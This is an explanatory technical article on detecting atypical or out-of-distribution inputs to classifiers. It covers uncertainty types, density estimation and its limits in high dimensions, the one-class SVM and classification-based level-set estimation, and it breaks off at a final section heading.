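# Detecting atypical inputs with distances and densities, and why the full input density is rarely needed

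## What it means for a model not to know an input

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy usually holds only for inputs that resemble those examples, so engineers also want a warning when an input is unlike the training data. Work on this problem has several names, including anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection. Much of it starts from the idea of estimating how the training inputs are distributed over the space of possible inputs, and distrusting a new input that falls where few of them lie.

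A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs turns each photograph into two probabilities, one for cat and one for dog, which add up to 1. If a photograph shows a dog so blurred that nobody could tell it from a cat, a good classifier gives each class a probability near 0.5. If it shows a screwdriver, the two probabilities still add up to 1, although neither class applies. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed set assumption, meaning that the model works as if cats and dogs were the only classes.

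Training does not determine which probabilities the network should give the screwdriver. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, including some deliberately ambiguous ones, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. On the ambiguous digits, the networks spread their probability over several classes, as they should. On the clothing, their outputs ranged from spread out to confident, and networks trained on the same data could differ on the same picture. A 50–50 output therefore doesn't show whether the input is the blurred dog or the screwdriver, and the network may well classify the screwdriver as a dog with near certainty.

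### Noise in the labels, gaps in the data

The uncertainty about the blurred dog is aleatoric, which means it comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels and more data would not reduce it. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the screwdriver, which is epistemic and comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a Swahili word. Before a fair toss, heads and tails are equally likely, and studying past tosses will not change that. Someone who knows no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. They add that the distinction depends on the setting. Two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate when a second is added, so the uncertainty about the blurred dog is irreducible only as long as the camera stays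 the same.

Probability theory offers a tidy way to keep the two apart. Write x for an input, y for its label, and p(x) for the in-domain density, the probability density of the inputs in the training distribution. The density of a labelled example then splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x)

In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) associate aleatoric uncertainty with p(y | x) and epistemic uncertainty with p(x). If blurred pets are common in the training set, the blurred dog has an ordinary p(x) and a p(y | x) near one half. For the screwdriver, p(x) is close to zero, so p(y | x), which equals p(x, y) divided by p(x), means little.

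Why should a low p(x) count as a lack of knowledge about the label? A rough count makes it plausible. Suppose there are N training examples, and a classifier estimates the chance of "dog" at x from the examples inside a small neighbourhood of volume V. About N · p(x) · V of them fall there. If the true chance is q, the variance of the estimate is

q(1 − q) / (N · p(x) · V)

so halving the density doubles the variance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point without the algebra: very flexible methods, neural networks included, infer locally, and ignorance sits wherever no examples have turned up. They accordingly describe low density as a proxy for high epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues reason from the definition. Epistemic uncertainty at x should be high while x is new and should fall once x joins the training set, and adding x to the training set does raise the estimated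 density there.

A simulation in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) gives some support. It used artificial images whose density was known exactly and a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The network's epistemic uncertainty was roughly inversely proportional to the density. However, the labels followed a simple linear rule, and the check can't be repeated on real photographs because their true density is unknown.

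Density is one factor in how much a model has learned about an input, and a proxy for the others. Label noise, the numerator of the variance formula, also matters. Where q is 0.5, the estimate needs about 25 times as many neighbours as where q is 0.99 to reach the same variance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, likewise lists smaller noise among the things that lower epistemic uncertainty.

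### Disagreement between the models that fit

Another common definition makes no mention of where the inputs lie. After training, many different settings of a network's weights w would fit the training data D about equally well. If all of them give the same prediction at x, it does not matter which is right. If they differ, the data have left something open. The usual measure is a mutual information:

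I(y; w | x, D) = H[p(y | x, D)] − E<sub>w</sub> H[p(y | x, w)]

Here H is entropy, which measures a distribution's uncertainty in bits, and p(y | x, D) is the prediction averaged over all plausible weights. The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the right weights, which is the aleatoric part. The difference is the number of bits we would learn about the weights by seeing the true label.

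Nobody can compute the average over all plausible weights of a large network exactly, so it is usually approximated with an ensemble of networks trained separately from different random starting points. In an ensemble of two, suppose both members give "dog" a probability of 0.5 for the blurred dog. The total uncertainty is 1 bit and the average of the members' entropies is also 1 bit, so the difference, which is the epistemic uncertainty, is zero. For the screwdriver, suppose one member gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The averaged prediction is still 0.5 and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

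The two definitions agree on this example, but they don't always, and *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists them as separate schools of thought. Suppose the data have ruled out every model but two, one predicting label 0 with certainty and the other predicting label 1 with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum under the disagreement definition. Under the density definition, it depends on how much training data lay near the input, which this second example doesn't specify.

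*JUCAL* gives an example of an input with low density on which an ensemble's members still disagree little. The input is the temperature of an electronic component, and the label is whether the component fails. The training data run from 10 °C to 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C has failed. A temperature of 500 °C is far outside the data, but few people would doubt that the component fails. In an ensemble of linear logistic regressions, where the log-odds of failure rise linearly with temperature, both kinds of uncertainty approach zero as the input moves further from the data.

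That certainty is justified only if the assumption behind it is correct. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw a small dataset on which every straight boundary that fits the data puts a query point in the same class. If quadratic boundaries are also allowed, the boundaries that fit the data disagree about the point's class. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an extreme example, a learner that considers only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have identified the right one, epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, even far from the data. Disagreement therefore grows with distance from the data only if the model class contains functions that agree near the data and diverge elsewhere. A density score does not depend on that assumption about the labels. It would flag the component at 500 °C, which is unnecessary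 if the trend continues but may be the only warning if it does not.

The definitions can also disagree when an input is typical but the model doesn't know its label. Suppose the inputs are account numbers from 1 to 10,000, all equally common, and the label is whether the account's owner has a dog. A sufficiently flexible model treats each label as fixed but unknown, independent of the others, and equally likely to be yes or no. Suppose it is trained on 5,000 numbers picked at random and then has to predict the label of a new one, say 4,711. This number has training examples all around it and its density is as high as any, but its neighbours carry no information about its label. Half of the models that fit the data predict a dog, and the mutual information is one bit. A density score doesn't flag the input, which is in a sense correct, since the input itself is not unusual.

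The textbook description of epistemic uncertainty as what "more data would reduce" needs qualifying, because the reduction depends on which data are added. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which every training example sits at one input and has a coin-flip label, while the query sits at a second input whose label depends on a hidden bit. The mutual information at the query stays at one bit (log 2) however many training examples are added, but a single label from the second input reduces it to zero. Density and disagreement both flag the query. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that with finite data the mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and can be far off.

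The distinction is even less clear in practice, where separate definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty don't guarantee distinct estimates. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from a wide range of methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, and the aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones.

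### Atypical is not the same as out-of-distribution

An atypical input lies in a region where the training distribution puts little probability. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The screwdriver is both, which makes the two ideas easy to confuse.

A photograph of a very rare breed of dog can come from the same distribution as the training set and still be atypical. A detector should flag such inputs too. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that predictions for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident, even when the inputs came from the ordinary test data. Conversely, suppose a kennel sends in only sharp photographs of golden retrievers. Their distribution differs from the training distribution, so every picture is out-of-distribution (OOD), but each could have appeared in the training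 set, and no score computed from one picture at a time can reliably pick them out. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) states that perfect detection is impossible in the general setting when the two distributions can produce the same inputs. D'Angelo and Henning note that no universal mathematical definition of an OOD input exists. A detector can therefore fail on a benchmark because it measured typicality badly or because the OOD inputs were typical.

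### Features, scores and thresholds

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and two pictures of the same dog can differ in nearly all of them. Most methods therefore work on the network's features, the vector of activations it computes for an input, usually taken from the next-to-last layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that vector has 2,048 entries, from which the final layer computes the class probabilities. However, a density over features is not the input density p(x). A network trained on cats and dogs learns to keep what separates the two, and may lose the details that show a screwdriver is neither.

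A method computes a score u(x) from the features, the pixels or the class probabilities. The score is meant to be higher for less typical inputs. The negative logarithm of the density p(x) would be one such score. A score used in place of the density is called a surrogate, and a common one is the distance from x to its nearest training examples in feature space.

To act on a score, an engineer needs a threshold. The common method is to compute scores for in-domain inputs not used in training, say 1,000 of them, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that 50 of the 1,000 lie above it. This requires no OOD examples and fixes the rate of false alarms at about 5%, but it does not determine how many OOD inputs will score below the threshold.

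Researchers usually compare scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the standard measure that does not depend on one threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-domain one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four in-domain inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD inputs score 4, 5, 7 and 8. The OOD inputs at 7 and 8 each score higher than all four in-domain inputs, and those at 4 and 5 each score higher than three. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 14 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. A threshold of 3.5 would catch all four OOD inputs with one false alarm, while a threshold of 6.5 would raise no false alarms but miss two OOD inputs.

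AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that flags 5% of in-domain inputs produces about 50 false alarms for each real one, even when the AUROC is excellent. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends adding the area under the precision-recall curve for such cases, since precision is the share of alarms that are real.

### The case against estimating the whole density

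AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score by its square root or logarithm leaves the 14 wins out of 16 unchanged. A surrogate that ranks inputs in the same order as the density would get the same AUROC, no matter how wrong its values were.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz remark in passing that estimating the entire in-domain density is neither necessary nor feasible, and that simpler estimates suffice. Each of these three claims could be true without the others.

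- **Is it infeasible?** Hüllermeier and Waegeman call density estimation a difficult problem that typically needs a lot of data. How much data depends on the number of dimensions, and on whether neural networks have changed the terms.
- **Is it unnecessary?** The ranking argument suggests so, and a yes-or-no warning needs even less, only the border between the dense region and the rest. But the argument takes for granted that low density is the right thing to look for.
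- **Do the surrogates suffice?** Only experiments can settle this, and the answer may differ between a screwdriver and a wolf. A distance in feature space can be cheap, sensible and still miss the inputs that matter, in which case the full density would be unnecessary and the simple replacement inadequate as well.

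## Estimating a density from samples, and why high dimensions defeat it

How hard it is to estimate the in-domain density depends mostly on how many numbers make up an input. With one number it is easy. Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*, lists the lengths of 107 eruptions of Old Faithful, a geyser in Yellowstone, which range from 1.67 to 4.93 minutes. To make a histogram, the oldest estimator, we divide the time axis into bins, say half a minute wide, count the eruptions in each, and divide every count by 107 and by the bin width. The result depends somewhat on where the bins start. Silverman shows that shifting them changes how wide and how far apart the peaks look.

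Centring a bin on the point in question removes that arbitrary choice. Of the 107 eruptions, 27 differ from 4 minutes by less than a quarter of a minute, so the estimated density there is 27 / (107 × 0.5), or about 0.50 per minute. Only four come that close to 3 minutes, which gives 0.07, and none come that close to 6. A detector based on this estimate would flag a 6-minute eruption. It would also rate a 3-minute one as fairly unusual, even though 3 minutes is nearer than 4 to the average length of 3.46 minutes. The average doesn't show that short and long eruptions are common and those in between are rare.

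The count still has a sharp edge, since an eruption just inside the bin counts fully and one just outside counts for nothing. The kernel density estimator replaces the edge with a smooth weight. For n training inputs x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> of d numbers each, it is

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1/h^d) K(‖x − x<sub>i</sub>‖ / h)

Here K is the kernel, a bump such as the bell curve, scaled to integrate to 1. The bandwidth h sets the width of the bump. Each training input contributes one bump of mass 1/n, and the estimate is the sum of these bumps.

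Wasserman's *Density Estimation* lecture notes explain that an estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth and only slightly on the shape of the kernel. In one example, with 1,000 draws from a density with five narrow peaks, a bandwidth of 0.05 gives a reasonable curve, 0.005 gives a jagged one, and 0.5 smooths the peaks away. The value of 0.05 came from cross-validation, which tests each bandwidth by leaving out one draw at a time and measuring how well an estimate from the rest predicts it.

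Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed checking neural networks by estimating the input density and treating inputs with low estimated density as novel. Many industries hesitated to use neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine operation, and Bishop identified inputs unlike the training data as an important potential source of error. Bishop examined how an input's novelty related to the reliability of the output in a network that monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil together with other fluids. The network's inputs were instrument readings, which contain far fewer numbers than a photograph, so their density is much easier to estimate.

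Even in one dimension, the estimate is worst for rare inputs, where a detector needs it. Silverman illustrates this with the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, the longest of which lasted 737 days. With a bandwidth of 20 days, the long spells are so sparse that they produce separate bumps in the estimate. A new spell of 737 days would then count as more typical than one of 690, only because one patient happened to stay 737 days. A bandwidth of 60 days still leaves a slight bump and already makes the main peak too wide. Some estimators use a wider bandwidth where examples are scarce, which helps but requires choosing more bandwidths.

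### Bias, variance and the number of dimensions

If we drew many training sets of size n from the same distribution and used each to estimate the density at one point x, the estimates would scatter around a mean. The bias is the gap between that mean and the true p(x). The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates.

The mean of the estimate is the true density averaged over a neighbourhood of x, with the kernel as the weight. In one dimension, a Taylor expansion gives the density at a nearby point:

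p(x + hv) ≈ p(x) + h v p′(x) + ½ h² v² p″(x)

Averaging over v leaves the first term unchanged. The second averages to zero because the kernel gives equal weight to both sides of x. The third remains, so the bias is proportional to h². At a peak, the estimate is too low because it includes the lower density on either side. More generally, if the density has smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives that stay within a fixed bound, the bias is at most a constant times h^β, although for β above 2 this requires kernels that go negative in places.

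A smaller bandwidth therefore reduces the bias, but it also leaves fewer examples to average over. About n · p(x) · h^d training inputs fall within the bandwidth of x, the same kind of count that made labels hard to learn in sparse regions. The relative variance of such a count is one divided by its mean. Multiplying by p(x)² gives a variance of about p(x) / (n h^d), and the total is

squared error ≈ A · h^(2β) + B / (n h^d)

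where A and B do not depend on n or h. The best bandwidth balances the two terms, which makes h proportional to n^(−1/(2β+d)). Substituting it back gives the rate at which the squared error falls:

n^(−2β/(2β+d))

For a density with bounded second derivatives, β is 2 and the rate is n^(−4/(4+d)), so halving the squared error requires 2^((4+d)/4) times as many samples. This factor is about 2.4 for d = 1, 11 for d = 10 and 67 million for d = 100. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the factor is 2^769, or about 3 × 10^231.

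That number follows from how the bias and variance depend on the bandwidth h. Halving the squared bias, which is proportional to h⁴, requires shrinking the bandwidth by only 16%. But the volume of the neighbourhood is proportional to h^3072, so this divides the volume by 2^768. Keeping the same number of neighbours then takes 2^768 times as many examples, and halving the variance as well takes twice that. Switching from pixels to a network's features doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the factor is still 2^513 for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50.

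The same sparsity shows up in distances. *The curse of dimensionality*, from a set of online statistics notes, gives a lower bound on the average distance from a new point to the nearest of n points spread evenly over a d-dimensional unit cube. The bound is proportional to n^(−1/d), so a thousand times as many points lower it by a factor of 32 in two dimensions but by only about 0.2% in 3,072 dimensions.

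### How many samples it takes

The factor of 2^((4+d)/4) describes the increase in samples needed to improve an estimate. Silverman calculated how many samples are needed for a decent first estimate. He considered a kernel estimator with the best possible bandwidth, applied to a normal distribution, and required the relative mean squared error at the centre to be below 0.1. An error of 0.1 means that the estimate is typically off by about 30%.

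| Dimensions | Samples needed (Silverman) | Factor to halve the squared error, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 19 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 223 | 4 |
| 6 | 2,790 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 43,700 | 8 |
| 10 | 842,000 | 11 |

The density of a normal distribution is easiest to estimate, in relative terms, at the centre, where the most examples lie, but a detector has to estimate it further out, where there are fewer.

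These sample sizes grow faster than the rate alone implies, because the constants also depend on the dimension. If the constants were the same, matching the accuracy of 50 observations in one dimension would take 50^(14/5), or about 57,000, in ten. *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation* (2015) cites a calculation for the normal distribution that puts the number at more than a million. In *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021) ran simulations with 100,000 samples and found that their own kernel method performed poorly above five dimensions unless many of the variables were irrelevant. They know of no classical kernel method that avoids this problem.

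A minimax theorem limits how well any estimator, including a neural network, can perform over the class of all densities with smoothness β. An estimator's worst-case expected squared error over this class is at least C · n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where C does not depend on n. Kernel estimators already achieve this rate, so no other estimator can have a faster worst-case rate. *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) credits the underlying results to Khas'minskii (1979) and Stone (1982).

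The proof constructs densities that the sample is too small to tell apart. It starts with a uniform density, divides the space into cells of side h, and adds a small ripple to each cell that raises the density in one half and lowers it in the other. Smoothness limits the height of the ripple to about h^β. A cell contains about n h^d training inputs, and their number varies at random by about √(n h^d), while the ripple moves only about n h^d · h^β of them from one half to the other. When n h^(2β+d) is below 1, the random variation exceeds this shift, and no method can reliably tell which half is higher. Every estimator then has a squared error of about h^(2β) for some density in the class. At the largest such h, this error is about n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

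### Data on a thin surface

All of this assumes that a density exists, but it may not. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane. The density at a point is the limit of the probability inside a disc around it, divided by the disc's area, as the disc shrinks. A disc of small radius ε centred at a point on the circle contains an arc of length about 2ε, which holds a share ε/π of the probability. Dividing by the disc's area, πε², gives 1/(π²ε). This is about 1 for ε = 0.1, 10 for ε = 0.01 and 100 for ε = 0.001, so it grows without limit as ε shrinks, while the density away from the circle is zero.

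Wasserman points out that the squared error makes no sense for such data and that cross-validation would choose a bandwidth of zero. A similar problem would arise with a training set of black-and-white photographs stored in colour. The red, green and blue values of each pixel are equal, so the images lie in a subspace with a third of the dimensions and have no density over the full space.

One can still define a density along the surface, such as probability per unit of length on the circle. That density is the same at every point on the circle and undefined for inputs off the circle, where a detector would need it most.

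Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, suggest that the curse of dimensionality comes as much from this lack of full rank, where the data do not spread out in every direction, as from sparse data. They are also less pessimistic about sample sizes, because measuring absolute error instead of squared error substantially lowers the number of samples required, and they give an example of a kernel estimate in ten dimensions. Absolute error is arguably the better measure, because half its integral is the largest error the estimate can make in the probability of any region. But minimax bounds similar to the one above hold for other measures of error, so the change helps in ten dimensions but does little in thousands.

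### How far structure helps

The minimax bound concerns the hardest density in a very large class, and photographs may be much easier. However, *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the kernel estimator converges slowly for almost every density. This follows from the calculation of its bias and variance, which does not assume a worst case. Other estimators can do better if the data have some structure to exploit. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) confirms that, without assuming such structure, the rate for the general smoothness classes must depend on the number of dimensions.

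Independence is the simplest structure. If the d numbers in an input were independent, their joint density would be the product of d one-dimensional densities, each of them easy to estimate. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, but it may be closer to the truth to assume that each number depends directly only on the one before it. The joint density then factors into d − 1 two-dimensional pieces. *CINDES* (2025), which turns density estimation into a classification problem for neural networks, shows that networks can converge faster on densities with this kind of hidden structure. *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* proves a similar result for diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators, without requiring the factorization to be specified in advance. Halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data at the two-dimensional rate,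 compared with 2^769 times as much under the general bound for CIFAR-10.

Another possibility is that images lie on or near a curved surface with few dimensions. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) cites an estimate of at most 43 intrinsic dimensions for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with more than 150,000 raw dimensions. Under this assumption, the intrinsic dimension essentially replaces the raw one in the bounds. This improves the bounds enormously, but with β = 2, halving the squared error would still take about 3,400 times as many photographs.

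Image generators evidently learn a great deal about the distribution of images, and *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models* (2026) calls low intrinsic dimension one possible explanation for their success. But generating realistic images is a different task from assigning the right density to a given image. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) constructs a generator that achieves the best possible rate for data on an unknown surface. Under the error measure used, a generator is good if smooth functions have nearly the same average over its samples as over the real data. Its samples lie on an estimated surface close to the true one. A new photograph will almost certainly lie slightly off the estimated surface, where the generator's distribution has density zero, just as it does for random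 noise. A detector therefore can't use this density to rank the photograph above the noise, even if the generator is excellent by its own error measure.

### Settling for a blurred density

Wasserman calls it hopeless to estimate the density precisely when d is large and proposes a lower standard, under which an estimate is adequate if it finds the regions that hold most of the probability. One-class methods pursue the same aim by drawing a boundary around the data without estimating a density. Wasserman's own first suggestion is to keep the kernel estimator, fix the bandwidth h, and stop trying to recover p. The target becomes the blurred density

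p<sub>h</sub>(x) = ∫ (1/h^d) K(‖x − u‖ / h) p(u) du

which is the density of a training input after adding random noise of size h. It is also the mean of the kernel estimate, so measured against this target the estimate has no bias. The largest error over all x then shrinks like √(log n / n), whatever the dimension. The blurred density exists even when p does not. Blurring the circle, for example, turns it into a ring with a finite density everywhere.

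The dimension has disappeared from the rate but not from the constants. The theorem behind this result bounds the probability of an error larger than ε by

c₁ · exp(−c₂ n h^d ε²)

When h is fixed, h^d is a constant, so it does not appear in the rate. For h = 0.5, it is about 0.001 in ten dimensions, so a million examples count as about a thousand. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 10^−925, and no sample could ever be large enough to make the bound useful for inputs scaled to the unit cube.

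A much larger bandwidth brings in more neighbours, but it may bring them all in at once. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than 1% of them lie within a distance of 22 of a typical new input, and about 95% lie within 23. Almost the whole useful range of bandwidths lies between those two values. Real images are far more clustered than this. *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator* (2018) shows that how fast a kernel estimate approaches its blurred target depends on the data's intrinsic dimension. On a surface with k dimensions, the share of examples within a small distance h is roughly proportional to h^k, however many pixels an image has. The blurred density is therefore a realistic target if k is small.

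Wasserman offers no clear rule for choosing h, and a bad choice can reverse the ranking. Blurring the circle with a bell curve of width 0.2 makes the density at its centre, where there are no training inputs, about 20,000 times lower than on the circle. With a width of 1, the density at the centre is 30% higher than on the circle, so a detector would rate the empty centre as more typical than every training input.

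## Finding where the data lie without estimating the density

A blurred density is easier to estimate than the exact one, but it still assigns a number to every input, while a detector only has to decide whether to flag an input. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a more general problem than the one at hand. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000) applies this principle to unfamiliar inputs by looking for a region that holds most of the data instead of estimating a density. Such a region exists even when the data have no density, as when all the points lie on a circle.

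### An ordering and a cut-off

Suppose a detector flags every input whose density is at most t. Take any strictly decreasing function g and define the score u(x) = g(p(x)). Then

p(x) ≤ t exactly when u(x) ≥ g(t)

so a detector that uses u with the threshold g(t) flags the same inputs. The AUROC also stays the same, since the order does.

For a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the density at distance r from the centre is

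p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−r²/2)

which falls steadily as r grows. Distance from the centre is therefore a perfect surrogate for this density. With 3,072 dimensions, the density at the centre is about 10^−1226, too small for a computer's standard number format, while a typical r is about 55. The function g has to be the same for all inputs, however. A surrogate that inflates the scores in one region but not in another changes the order.

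An alarm with a fixed threshold t needs even less than an ordering of inputs by density. It needs only one level set, the region where p(x) exceeds t. An ordering gives the level sets for every threshold but not the value of t that belongs to each, while the full density gives both. Menon and Williamson, in *A loss framework for calibrated anomaly detection*, propose a target between a single level set and the full density. Their method estimates the density only where it is below t, and elsewhere determines only that the density is above t. It can therefore still grade the flagged inputs by how unusual they are.

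Many errors in the density estimate also don't change the decision, so accuracy matters mainly where the true density is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and the true density is 0.5, an estimate of 0.06 is too low by a factor of about eight but still leads to the right decision.

### The one-class support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Schölkopf and colleagues had only one class, so they separated the data from the origin instead. A fixed function Φ first maps each input to a vector in a space with very many dimensions. These vectors are not a network's features, since no training goes into Φ, and nobody has to compute them. The method needs only their dot products, which a kernel supplies:

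k(x, x′) = Φ(x) · Φ(x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / c)

Every input has k(x, x) = 1, so all the vectors have length 1. The kernel is always positive, so the angle between any two vectors is less than 90 degrees. The data therefore lie on one part of a sphere, and a flat cut can always separate them from the origin. In the original input space, the data's side of the cut corresponds to a region of almost any shape, which can include several separate pieces.

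For n training inputs, the method solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ<sub>i</sub> ξ<sub>i</sub> − b

subject to w · Φ(x<sub>i</sub>) ≥ b − ξ<sub>i</sub> and ξ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0

Here w is the direction of the cut, b is its offset, and ξ<sub>i</sub> measures how far training example i falls on the wrong side. The distance from the origin to the cut is b/‖w‖, so the first and last terms push the cut outward, which tightens the region around the data. The middle term charges for every example left outside, and ν, a number between 0 and 1, sets the price. The resulting detector flags x when

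Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, x) < b

The weights α<sub>i</sub> come from solving an equivalent problem, which is to minimise ½ Σ<sub>ij</sub> α<sub>i</sub>α<sub>j</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) over weights that add up to 1 and each lie between 0 and 1/(νn).

These limits on the weights explain what ν means. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, no weight can exceed 0.02. Every training example outside the region has the maximum weight, and the weights add up to 1, so at most 50 examples, or 5%, can be outside. For the same reason, at least 50 examples must be support vectors, which are the examples with a weight above zero. In general, ν is an upper limit on the share of examples outside and a lower limit on the share of support vectors, and under mild conditions both shares approach ν as the training set grows.

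The sum over the training examples looks like a kernel density estimate, and at ν = 1 it is one, because the weights sum to 1 and none can exceed 1/n, so each equals 1/n. With a small ν, most weights are zero, because examples well inside the region drop out of the sum. The sum then no longer follows the density in the interior, but detecting atypical inputs doesn't require it to.

Schölkopf and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits known to include badly segmented and mislabelled images. They appended each digit's label to its pixels, so that a wrong label could also make an example stand out, and looked at the 20 digits with the most extreme scores. Most were atypical or had the wrong label. This shows that the method can find strange examples, but the test doesn't measure how many it misses.

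The user still has to choose the kernel width c. In a two-dimensional example with ν = 0.5, reducing c from 0.5 to 0.1 made the method treat a few stray points as a meaningful part of the data. Schölkopf and colleagues left open how to choose the width. The choice is difficult because nobody knows the true region, which makes it hard to tell which of two estimates is better.

### Data against a reference distribution

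Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, solved this problem by turning the search for a level set into ordinary two-class classification. Their approach needs a reference distribution μ, such as the uniform distribution over a box that contains the data. Let h(x) be the density of the training distribution relative to μ, meaning how many times as often training inputs fall near x as draws from μ do. An input counts as anomalous if h(x) is at most some level ρ.

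Now build a labelled data set. With probability s, take an input from the training distribution and give it the label y = 1. Otherwise, draw one from μ and give it the label −1. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an input at x is a real one:

P(y = 1 | x) = s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s)

This exceeds one half exactly when s h(x) > 1 − s, or h(x) > (1 − s)/s. If s = 1/(1 + ρ), the right-hand side equals ρ, so the best possible classifier for this data set accepts exactly the inputs in the level set.

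For Old Faithful's eruption durations, a uniform reference between 1 and 6 minutes has a density of 0.2 per minute. The estimated density of eruptions was about 0.50 per minute at 4 minutes and 0.075 at 3 minutes, so h is 2.5 and 0.375. For ρ = 0.5, s is 2/3, and the formula gives 0.83 at 4 minutes and 0.43 at 3 minutes. The classifier therefore classifies the 3-minute eruption as a reference draw, and the detector flags it.

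The formula increases strictly with h, so a classifier with accurate probabilities would give the whole density. Menon and Williamson show that the training loss determines which of the two problems the classifier solves. Some losses require accurate probabilities everywhere, while others require only that each probability be on the correct side of one half.

The reduction also provides the missing yardstick. The natural measure of error is the size of the region where the estimated and the true level sets differ, but nobody can compute it without knowing the true one. The classifier's error rate is

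(1/(1 + ρ)) · (share of the training distribution flagged) + (ρ/(1 + ρ)) · (share of μ accepted)

and held-out inputs and fresh draws from μ suffice to estimate both shares. Steinwart and colleagues prove that this error rate approaches its minimum exactly when the region of disagreement shrinks to nothing. The reason is that each wrongly placed input adds |2P(y = 1 | x) − 1| to the excess error, which is zero only on the border itself. The proof assumes that the density has no plateau exactly at ρ. It gives a justification for an older trick, adding artificial negative examples to the training set, as long as they come from μ and have the right total weight.

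Steinwart and colleagues then trained an SVM on the two-class problem and compared it with the one-class SVM and two density models, a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians. They tuned all four methods to minimise the error rate above on validation data. In the first experiment, each input consisted of ten numbers, each the average of two to five uniform random numbers from a shared pool, so the data were approximately normal. In the second, they added 1 to the last number in half of the inputs, which produced two clusters. Both experiments used 1,000 inputs and 2,000 reference draws for training, and 100,000 of each for testing.

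The density models did best on the first two data sets, the single Gaussian and the mixture on the first and the mixture alone on the second. The new SVM came next for most values of ρ. The one-class SVM was clearly worse at small ρ, which is the useful range if anomalies are rare. The third experiment used 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer, summarised in 11,664 hourly records of 12 numbers each. The new SVM and the mixture were nearly tied on these data, and both did much better than the single Gaussian and the one-class SVM at almost every ρ. Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class SVM, which doesn't use a reference distribution.

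In these results, estimating the density was unnecessary but did no harm when the model had the right shape, which is a narrower claim than Vapnik's principle might suggest. A Gaussian in ten dimensions has only 65 parameters, and 1,000 examples are plenty to fit them. The kernel density estimator, which assumes no particular shape, did so much worse in every experiment that Steinwart and colleagues left out its results. This is unsurprising, given Silverman's estimate that it needs 842,000 samples in ten dimensions.

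The experiments also measured only how well each method found the level set, not how many intrusions it would catch. Steinwart and colleagues warn that a detector can be excellent at finding the level set and still be very poor at catching intrusions.

### A false-alarm rate that holds for any score

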